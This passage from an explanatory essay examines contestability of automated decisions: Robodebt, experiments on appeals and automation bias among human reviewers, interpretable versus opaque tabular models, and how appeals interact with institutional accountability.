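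Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a year by working full time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then studied and claimed benefits for the other 13. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and calculate that she owed the government money.

A schoolchild could follow this formula, so the model's complexity can't be what made the debts hard to contest. One difficulty was that people didn't know about the averaging, which made Robodebt similar to our bank's secret points table. The department asked people to confirm or correct their income for the year, and someone who confirmed the correct total might not realise that the software would spread it over the wrong months.

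The greater difficulty was the burden of proof. Under Australian law, the department had to establish that a debt existed. Before Robodebt, its staff often investigated mismatches themselves and could get pay records from employers. Robodebt left this work to recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements from as far back as 2010, sometimes from employers that had closed. If they couldn't, the department kept using the average. Even a recipient who understood the formula would have lost without the documents.

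Winning an appeal didn't help other recipients. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to a higher level that did publish its decisions, but it accepted the losses and carried on. Each new recipient therefore had to build a case from scratch, without knowing that others had already won with the same argument.

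The scheme ended after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded it had no valid basis for her debt. A judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

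A rule that based people's power to contest decisions only on the type of model would have helped them very little against either system. A rule based on whether people could find out why a decision went against them would have helped more, because neither system's decisions came with an explanation. But many Robodebt recipients no longer had their payslips, so an explanation would have come too late to be useful. They needed the department to prove its claim, and it should have had to do that however simple its software was.

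### What people want from a challenge

Researchers have also asked people what they think of challenges, mostly by describing imaginary decisions. In a 2022 study called *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning.

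A year later, Yurrita and colleagues published an experiment with 267 people on an imaginary loan application. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether she could appeal. The option to appeal made people rate the procedure as fairer, and the explanation made them feel better informed. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate the decision as fairer overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

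That experiment became part of a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). A later study in the thesis did find that people saw decisions as fairer when a human intervened, but their view also depended on who the human was, what type of model the organisation used and where the data came from. So telling people only that "a human was involved" may be too vague to have a consistent effect.

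These results measure only impressions. None of the imaginary applicants had to find a payslip or wait 65 days, and an appeal that nobody ever won might still have raised the ratings. The results do suggest that people value an appeal in addition to an explanation, which is some evidence against treating the two as interchangeable.

The thesis also includes interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Yurrita Semperena concludes that people's ability to contest decisions depends heavily on others, such as the officials they deal with and third parties who help them. Together, they have to work out what happened and who is responsible. If that holds more widely, challenge rates may be low partly because many people have nobody to ask. A right that assumes people are well informed and can contest a decision alone would then suit few of them.

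### Do people challenge opaque systems less?

None of the records or experiments described here compares challenge rates between systems that are easier and harder to understand. The insurers don't report which refusals came from software. The platforms report how automated their decisions are, which doesn't show how hard those systems are to understand. Facebook's automated tools include easily understood ones, such as limits on how fast an account can post and programs that recognise copies of banned images, as well as learned models that may be much harder to explain.

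Success rates alone could also mislead. At the bank with 500 mistakes among its 10,000 refusals, 51% of appeals succeeded because people could often tell that the bank had made a mistake. Suppose the bank switches to a learned model that makes just as many mistakes, and applicants can no longer tell. If 3% of refused applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was right, 285 appeals come from people the bank was right to refuse and 15 from people it wrongly refused, so only 5% of appeals succeed. The bank could present the lower success rate as proof that the new model is far better, although it now corrects 15 mistakes instead of 200.

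A fair comparison would therefore need two systems that make similar decisions with similar stakes, and researchers would have to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. A partial comparison may be possible in Germany, where researchers could look at how many people disputed SCHUFA's old score and its new, calculable one, and how often the bureau then corrected its data. They would have to allow for the publicity around the new score and for people who complained mainly because their rating had dropped.

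## Do human reviewers correct the mistakes of systems they cannot see into?

Most rights to contest an automated decision lead to review by a person. If our applicant objects to her refusal, a bank employee opens her file, looks at the model's output, and keeps or reverses the refusal. Whether review makes the bank's decisions more accurate depends on how often employees reverse wrong refusals and how often they reverse correct ones. Researchers have measured both, but mostly among people using a machine's advice in routine work rather than people hearing appeals.

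### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

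Professionals who make lending and hiring decisions don't always follow an AI's advice, but they may not reject it in the right cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever AI it came from, so they were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice. The European Commission (2025), whose researchers ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In another experiment, which *BiasLab* (2026) cites, people chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose equally from the different groups.

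Reviewers can also defer selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Officers therefore have a chance to catch faulty advice that seems wrong to them. But if our bank's reviewer already thinks people with short credit histories are bad risks, the model's refusal will seem sensible, and the reviewer will have little reason to investigate.

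Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience seem to have made them less likely to follow incorrect advice but no more likely to accept correct advice. A bank that only tells its reviewers to be sceptical might get the same result.

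### When a person adds something to a machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by the usual spread of results within a group.

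On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks, and found that combining people with an AI was less accurate than the AI alone in one and more accurate in the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

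A reviewer who tries to predict repayment better than our bank's learned model, using the same several hundred facts, is probably in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. A reviewer who learns that the missed payment belongs to a namesake has information the model lacks, which is more like recognising the bird. The comparison is loose, because Vaccaro and colleagues studied who was better at a whole task, not who had better information in one case. They also warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

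### Reviewers and newer models

Large language models have made the first position more common. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied caseworkers who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Without help, they answered 49% of difficult eligibility questions correctly. Suggestions from chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. They would have done much better by copying every suggestion. However, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy.

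A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects people from wrong suggestions. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since these scores also include the three cases without them.

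Reviewers also miss errors when checking is their only job. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in a 2025 study caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a problem but left their own rating unchanged.

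### Judges who overrule the risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in one large American city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges departed from its recommendation in 18% of cases. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so there is a clear test of whether their departures helped.

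The economists compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct of those defendants with the misconduct expected from the 80% whom the tool rated lowest risk. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the economists could estimate this from the defendants whom other judges released.

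On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done as well or better by choosing at random. The remaining 10%, who beat the tool, were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, and they appeared to make better use of facts that the tool ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

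The tool was a points table, and the judges had received training in how it worked and had the full list of factors, so opacity can't explain these poor results. Seeing into a system does not ensure that a reviewer will correct it well. But these reviews were very different from contested cases. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, and the hearing that followed generally lasted less than five minutes.

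Other field studies suggest that risk scores make less difference than supporters or critics expect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw another risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made neither kind of error significantly more or less often than judges who didn't see them. The influence of Virginia's sentencing tool declined over time, the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias. When judges departed from that tool's advice, Black defendants also tended to receive longer sentences.

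Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning. Nearly all of this field evidence is therefore about tools that resemble our bank's tables, and it can't show how judges would treat a score that nobody could explain.

The consequences reviewers face for overriding a system may matter as much as what they can see. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The recommendations probably made leniency less risky for judges, for example by partly shielding them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

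The extra work of overriding a system can also disadvantage the person affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. Officially, caseworkers have the final say. But a member of a civil-society organisation pointed out that they may be short of time, and may have to write a report justifying any departure from the tool's advice to staff who check it. They don't have to write a report if they agree with a wrong refusal.

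Making reviewers answer to the public doesn't reliably improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Our applicant's reviewer might see only the model's output, the output with an explanation, or the underlying evidence and anything new the applicant sends. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across their experiments, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, although people often assume that an explanation is what makes the review more than a formality.

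Explanations can even make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations written by a language model increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and their accuracy did not improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70% to 75%, while the share who overrode incorrect advice stayed at about 40%. This improved accuracy, but it does not help a person whom the system has wrongly refused.

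The result was very different on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations by a language model raised the share of wrong predictions that people corrected, from 27.5% to 47.5%. Total accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can compare the explanation with the text and notice where the reasoning fails. If the explanation for a bank model's refusal is "short credit history", it sounds sensible and the reviewer can confirm that the history is short, but nothing in the file shows whether this applicant will repay.

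Pointing the reviewer to the evidence can work well when the dispute is about a record. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program for people who check lawsuits over unpaid debts when the person sued has not responded. The program cited the relevant evidence for each legal requirement. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they needed over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. A reviewer with a similar program might quickly find that our applicant's missed payment has someone else's address on it.

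Even reviewers who can check the evidence may not do so. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources that AI search tools link to. A bank could require its reviewers to record which documents they opened, or withhold the model's score until they had formed their own view. The experiments described here tested neither measure.

### What changes when somebody objects

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that human oversight does not make it safe for governments to use algorithms. People, including experts, tend to defer to automated advice. When they depart from it, they usually do so in the wrong cases, and they can introduce their own biases. Policies that rely on human oversight therefore give the public a false sense of security, and can leave frontline officials answering for faults in a system that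 someone else chose.

In *How AI Can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that software decide every case first and that a human review only the decisions somebody appeals. The reviewer could weigh circumstances that are hard to quantify, and the organisation would keep most of the efficiency of automation. Their examples come from medicine, such as allocating organs for transplant.

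The two positions are closer than they look, because Green's evidence is mostly about people who oversee every decision, and a reviewer who hears appeals sees a different mix of cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that our bank refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them by mistake. Suppose also that its reviewers reverse 44% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, the same rates at which the experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with the AI.

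| What the reviewers see | Wrong refusals among them | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Effect on total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 refusals | 500 | 220 | 950 | 730 more |
| 390 appeals from people who can often tell that something went wrong | 200 | 88 | 19 | 69 fewer |
| 300 appeals from people who cannot tell | 15 | About 7 | About 29 | About 22 more |

The same reviewers do harm when they check every decision but help when they hear only well-founded appeals. If opacity prevents people from knowing when to appeal, as in the last row, an appeal system loses its main advantage over routine oversight.

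In general, let m be the share of mistaken decisions among those reviewed, c the share of mistakes that reviewers reverse, and f the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

m × c > (1 − m) × f.

With c at 44% and f at 10%, review is worthwhile only if more than about 19% of the cases are mistakes, assuming a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong approval. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad, which may be reasonable for a benefit that someone lives on, the threshold drops to just over 4%, and even checking all 10,000 refusals becomes slightly worthwhile.

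An objection also warns the reviewer that the decision may be wrong. The nearest evidence on warnings is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, half of them with planted errors. Some of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the outputs of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

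A complaint is a less precise warning than that traffic light, which distinguished doubtful recommendations from sound ones, because everyone who appeals says the decision was wrong. Our bank could give the reviewer something closer to the traffic light by reporting how many equally good models would have approved the applicant. Nobody would need to understand any of the models to do this.

The reviewers in these experiments never heard from the people affected. The experiments therefore probably understate how often a reviewer would catch an error when the applicant can prove that someone else has the same name. The measured rates may be about right when she can say only that the refusal must be a mistake. An opaque model leaves more applicants in the second position. A good reviewer can partly make up for this by asking questions, since an applicant may have an explanation for her short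 credit history but not realise that it counted against her.

### What makes review worth having

A decision maker can influence each term in the inequality. The share of mistakes among the cases under review rises when people can tell that something is wrong, which requires notice and access to their own data. It also rises if the bank itself refers doubtful refusals for review, such as those on which its models disagree, instead of waiting for appeals.

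Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have evidence that the model lacked and can check it against documents. The successful bail judges are encouraging because they outperformed a tool that most of their colleagues made worse. But the judges' skill varied so much that it matters who the reviewer is. Working conditions matter too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on software. A reviewer who must write a report to reverse a decision, but not to uphold it, has a further reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

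It is harder to limit how many correct refusals reviewers reverse, because they hear evidence only from the applicant. It would help to let reviewers overrule the model only when it lacked a specific fact or got one wrong, not when they just feel it was too harsh. But the worst bail judges also acted on specific facts, such as an out-of-state address, that predicted little.

A bank can use the researchers' method to measure how well its reviewers do. It can mix files with known errors and files known to be correct into the real appeals, then count how many of each the reviewers reverse. This works as well for the learned model as for the tables, because it tests the reviewers and not their understanding of the system.

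## What do contestability, accountability and accuracy cost one another?

If reviewers often miss an opaque model's mistakes, the bank could use a model that people can understand. Its managers may object that such a model would make more mistakes to begin with, and that disclosing how the bank scores people would help fraudsters and competitors. A critic of the bank may worry instead that a generous appeals process lets it satisfy the few people who complain without fixing a faulty system. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy many times and found it real but often small. The harm from disclosure has mostly been asserted rather than shown. Whether appeals protect a faulty system depends on what the bank has to do after someone wins an appeal.

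### Do models that people can follow make more mistakes?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that decision makers should use interpretable models in high-stakes cases instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She wrote that simple models can often match complex ones on tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as loan files). *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand, who had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested the idea on two public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it, partly because people understood the opaque models about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones.

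Both kinds of model have improved since then. The strongest opaque models for this kind of data are now *tabular foundation models*, which learn in advance from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table from the examples in it. Among transparent models, an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) adds up separate scores for each fact about a person and for some pairs of facts. It works like a points table with a curve in place of each row, so our applicant could see how much the missed payment had counted against her.

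*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested many models on four collections of datasets. The table shows the average share of correct answers for four of the models. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, CatBoost is an older opaque method that combines many decision trees, and logistic regression is a weighted sum like those behind many traditional credit scores.

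| Collection | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Rudin's claim is largely right for the older kind of opaque model. CatBoost beat the EBM by two points at most, and narrowly lost to it on one collection. The EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and most of that gap appeared with the newer models. Logistic regression is much further behind. The EBM also trails TabICLv2 by more when the task is to predict an amount instead of a category. On 119 such datasets, its typical error was about 25% larger.

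In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. They measured how often a model, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, ranked the defaulter as riskier. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, got 76.4% of such pairs right, compared with 75.0% for CatBoost. Logistic regression did worse than TabPFN-3 on every dataset. On six of the larger ones, with the default rate set at 15%, logistic regression scored 71.6% and TabPFN-3 scored 78.3%. But they did not test an EBM, so their results don't show that a lender has to choose between accuracy and a model it can explain.

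They also found that TabPFN-3, the best model at ranking borrowers, underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank using TabPFN-3 with a fixed cut-off would therefore approve too many people unless it adjusted the estimates first.

A large bank may lose less accuracy than these comparisons suggest. Eisenberg and colleagues trained each model on at most 1,600 records. In the loan study, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell from 2.3 points with 750 records to 0.9 with 30,000. If EBMs are about as accurate as CatBoost on large datasets, as they are on small ones, TabPFN-3's lead over them should shrink too.

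### The price of being able to check

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends largely on how strictly "interpretable" is defined. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that models that add up a separate score for each fact lose accuracy when facts matter mainly in combination. In a bicycle rental example from Koike's *BAM* (2026), a simple weighted sum had a typical error of 142. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) that gave each fact its own curve reduced this to 100, and one that could also score pairs of facts reduced it to 49.

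Koike objects that the last of these models isn't really readable, because its charts are too jagged for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative adds up 15 smooth hill- or valley-shaped surfaces, each covering two facts, and had an error of 66. It did much better than the EBM that took facts one at a time, but requiring charts that people can check still reduced accuracy considerably. On three yes-or-no tasks, the same requirement lowered the score by less than two points, and on one of them it made no difference.

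Nobody can safely guess in advance how much accuracy an interpretable model will give up. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, which is interpretable, scored 0.70 against 0.72 for a leading opaque method on one dataset, but 0.22 against 0.64 on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for yes-or-no predictions, the measurable features of a dataset gave no useful guidance on which method would do best. A bank that says it needs an opaque model should therefore have to show results on its own data. The paper also found that methods that search for the simplest possible model take much longer to train, though a bank can bear the extra training time more easily than an applicant can bear a wrong refusal.

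Some researchers try to avoid the choice by adding an explainable last step to an opaque model. Eisenberg and colleagues' method finds up to 400 past cases similar to the new one and uses them to fit a weighted sum for that person alone. It came within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on all four collections. Our applicant could redo the sum, but an opaque model would have chosen the past borrowers it was based on. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a fact with a weight of zero may still have influenced which cases the model chose, so a zero beside her postcode would not prove that her postcode had no effect.

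*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a method that presents each prediction as a weighted average of past cases, and reports no loss of accuracy on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues tested the same method and found it 0.5 to 4.6 points behind TabICLv2, so its effect on accuracy is still in dispute.

There is less evidence on language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that routes most of its computation through a layer of concepts, over 33,000 of which have names people can understand. On standard tests, it scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so interpretability may explain only part of the difference. In smaller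 experiments, the performance loss from the concept layer stayed roughly constant as the models grew.

But about 12% of what determined Steerling-8B's output bypassed the concepts, and the model had learned three unnamed concepts for each named one. Madsen and colleagues found that the model lost too much ability when they closed the bypass. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports that interpretable language models with such a bypass close most of the gap with opaque ones in predicting text. An employer that screens CVs with a much larger model cannot conclude from either result that an interpretable one would do the job as well.

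### How much accuracy could appeals recover?

These comparisons cover only the model's first answer, but people can appeal some of the mistakes. In the earlier example, two banks each began with 500 mistaken refusals. After appeals, the bank whose applicants could often tell that something had gone wrong had 431 mistakes, and the other had about 522. If its rates of appeal and reversal had stayed the same, the first bank could have started with about 610 mistaken refusals, 22% more than the second, and still ended with the same number of mistakes as the second.

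In the four collections, the EBM made 9%, 13%, 25% and 30% more mistakes than TabICLv2. By the standard of the invented banks, appeals would make up for the EBM's lower accuracy in two collections but not in the other two. The 22% depends entirely on how many people appeal and how good the reviewers are, so it isn't an estimate for any real lender. Appeals also don't correct the approval of loans that the bank should have refused. Still, the example shows that appeals can make a bigger difference than an accuracy gap of the size researchers have measured.

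Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) take a firmer position in *Challenging the Machine*, which makes 17 recommendations for US government systems after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. One is that if a system could cost someone a federal loan or a benefit, its designers must choose a technique that the people affected, or their representatives, can understand. On a task like the average one in TALENT, an agency that followed this rule might make 221 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions instead of 170. The increase is hard to justify if few of the 51 extra people would ever appeal. The rule is easier to defend where the agency has tested both kinds of model and found them about equally accurate.

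### What could people do with the information?

Suppose our bank's table gives eight points for a landline number, because people with landlines have tended to repay. Once the table is public, anybody can get a landline to earn the points, and having one soon predicts nothing. The bank has to drop the item, and its scores become slightly less accurate. But if the table gives eight points for paying off a credit card, people who do so to earn the points become better risks. Disclosure therefore harms accuracy mainly when a score relies on facts that people can easily change without becoming more likely to repay.

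Claims about how often this happens rest largely on assumption. The Dutch government used this argument to keep SyRI secret, but the judges could not assess the risk. SCHUFA's published score could provide better evidence. If it gets steadily worse at predicting missed payments while the bureau's unpublished models remain as accurate as before, gaming would be a likely cause.

The argument for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where some people under scrutiny are trying to deceive the system. Even there, a wrongly accused person rarely needs the full list of warning signs. The claimants in Michigan needed to know that the agency had spread their earnings evenly over a quarter, and a dishonest claimant could have done little with that information.

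Competitors might copy a model by submitting files and recording the results. Suppose the bank's table has four lines with five bands each, and the bank reveals the total score for any file an applicant submits. Someone could start with one file and change one line at a time. Each line has four other bands to try, so working out the whole table takes 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 queries, which a few applicants could manage by sharing their results. The same 17 queries would reveal very little about a model that combines several hundred facts. Letting people test alternative inputs is therefore riskiest for the simplest models, although a bank can slow copying by answering only "approved" or "refused".

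A copied model may also be worth less than it used to be. Baesens and colleagues expect that if foundation models become widely available, lenders will compete less on their methods and more on their data and how well they use it. A rival gains little by copying a model that it can rent from the same supplier. The bank's loan records would still be valuable, but an applicant doesn't need other people's records to dispute her own. Explanations that name similar past borrowers are an exception, because they could expose those borrowers' finances. More generally, *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites research in which privacy attacks succeeded more often when attackers had explanations as well as predictions.

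Confidential inspection limits most of these risks. A court or an independent expert can examine the model in private and tell the applicant whether it treated her correctly, without revealing how it works to competitors or would-be cheats. The CJEU's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case already requires companies to submit claimed secrets to a court or regulator in this way. Inspection works well for a secret points table, but it can't make a complex model simple, and even the Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores. Somebody must also pay the expert, and the applicant has to trust findings she can't check.

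Landau and colleagues would never let government contractors use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. They concede that a system's internal logic may be useless to the person challenging it, but they don't want it withheld as a trade secret before anyone can find out. This seems reasonable for public contracts, since the agency can state the condition before anyone bids and a company that dislikes it can choose not to bid.

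People could also misuse the appeal process. Landau and colleagues call for research on "out-of-control" contestability, such as AI bots that flood an agency with comments on a proposed rule. Language models also make it easy to write an objection to a loan refusal. If thousands of people with no real grievance sent one, a smaller share of appeals would involve mistakes, and reviewers might then do more harm than good.

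### Winning a case without fixing the system

Appeals can reveal faults that affect many other people. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor how many challenges they receive and what they are about, because a high rate may mean that the agency should redesign the system or stop using it. They also want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way to go back to making decisions without it. This is good advice, but a low rate of challenges is weak evidence that a system works well, especially when the system is opaque.

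A process that relies on complaints also puts the work on the people who were harmed. Landau and colleagues point out that poor people find government decisions especially hard to contest. Many cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can mean confusing paperwork and time away from a job or from caring for relatives. Pi cites critics who consider appeals an undue burden on the individual.

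The institution may find it cheapest to leave the fault unrepaired. Suppose a fault in our bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, each correction costs the bank $500, and repairing the model would cost $100,000. If 20 of those people appeal and win each year, the bank spends $10,000 a year on corrections, so the repair would take ten years to pay for itself. Australia's welfare department did much the same with Robodebt when it accepted its losses in individual cases and kept the scheme running.

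If one successful appeal obliged the bank to reopen similar cases and correct all 1,000 refusals, the fault would cost $500,000 a year, and a repair would pay for itself in under three months. But the bank would also have far more reason to fight the first appeal, or to quietly offer the applicant her loan before anyone ruled on it. A rule that helps everyone else could therefore make things harder for the person who complains first, and this seems to be the real conflict between individual and institutional accountability.

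| Method | Who has to act | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The person harmed | One decision | The institution can concede the case and carry on |
| Audit | The institution, a regulator or an outside expert | Errors that nobody has noticed | Auditors find only what they test for, and may not reopen any decision |
| Group action | A few claimants with a lawyer or an organisation behind them | Many past decisions, with compensation | It is slow, and a settlement may leave the system in place |
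| Duty to reopen | The institution, after one successful challenge | Everyone affected by the same fault | The institution has a reason to resist or buy off the first challenge |

The methods work best together. In Michigan, claimants sued, the agency then reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings, and claimants later received compensation through a class action. An audit could also make less depend on the first appeal, because the regulator would find the fault whether or not the bank settled with the person who appealed.

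To reopen cases, an institution has to identify everyone affected by the same fault. With a points table, the bank can look up every file that lost points on the faulty line. With a learned model, it can repair the model, rerun the old files and see which results change. It can do this without understanding the model, but some results would change only because retraining always alters a few borderline ones. The bank would therefore need to retrain several times and look for refusals that the repaired models consistently reverse.

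*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, by Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, adds that people inside an organisation can contest a system too. It counts whistleblowing as one form of this and argues for a workplace culture in which staff can criticise the software or refuse to use it. A loan officer who notices the same strange refusal ten times in a week has evidence that no single applicant could collect. The paper also argues that when someone challenges a decision, the operator should have to prove it was fair.

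### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, but who may have had very little control over it. That person shields the system and its makers from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) describes a similar danger in the professions, where new technology can take control away from people and still leave them responsible for its failures.

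Suppose a loan officer at our bank has to approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If the applicant later complains that nobody noticed her namesake, the bank can truthfully say that an officer approved the decision. But the bank set the workload and chose the model, and the officer could not realistically have found the mistake. Landau and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which an officer may lend only to people with credit scores above 580. The officer refuses an applicant who scores 580, but the software has in effect made the decision.

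The right to human review can therefore weaken accountability, because it attaches a person's name to every disputed decision. Green had the same worry about frontline officials. Nobody has measured how often this happens in lending or benefits, so the concern rests on case studies and reasoning about incentives. It is still a good reason to make the bank liable for what its reviewers do, and to discipline reviewers only for mistakes they had the time and information to prevent.

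*Shaping Our Tools* suggests giving professionals more control to match their responsibility. Its main example is software that predicts which documents matter in a lawsuit. Lawyers should be able to question and challenge its predictions while they work, instead of discovering a problem in court. A bank could give its loan officers the same ability, and they would have a real chance to prevent mistakes that applicants would otherwise have to contest.

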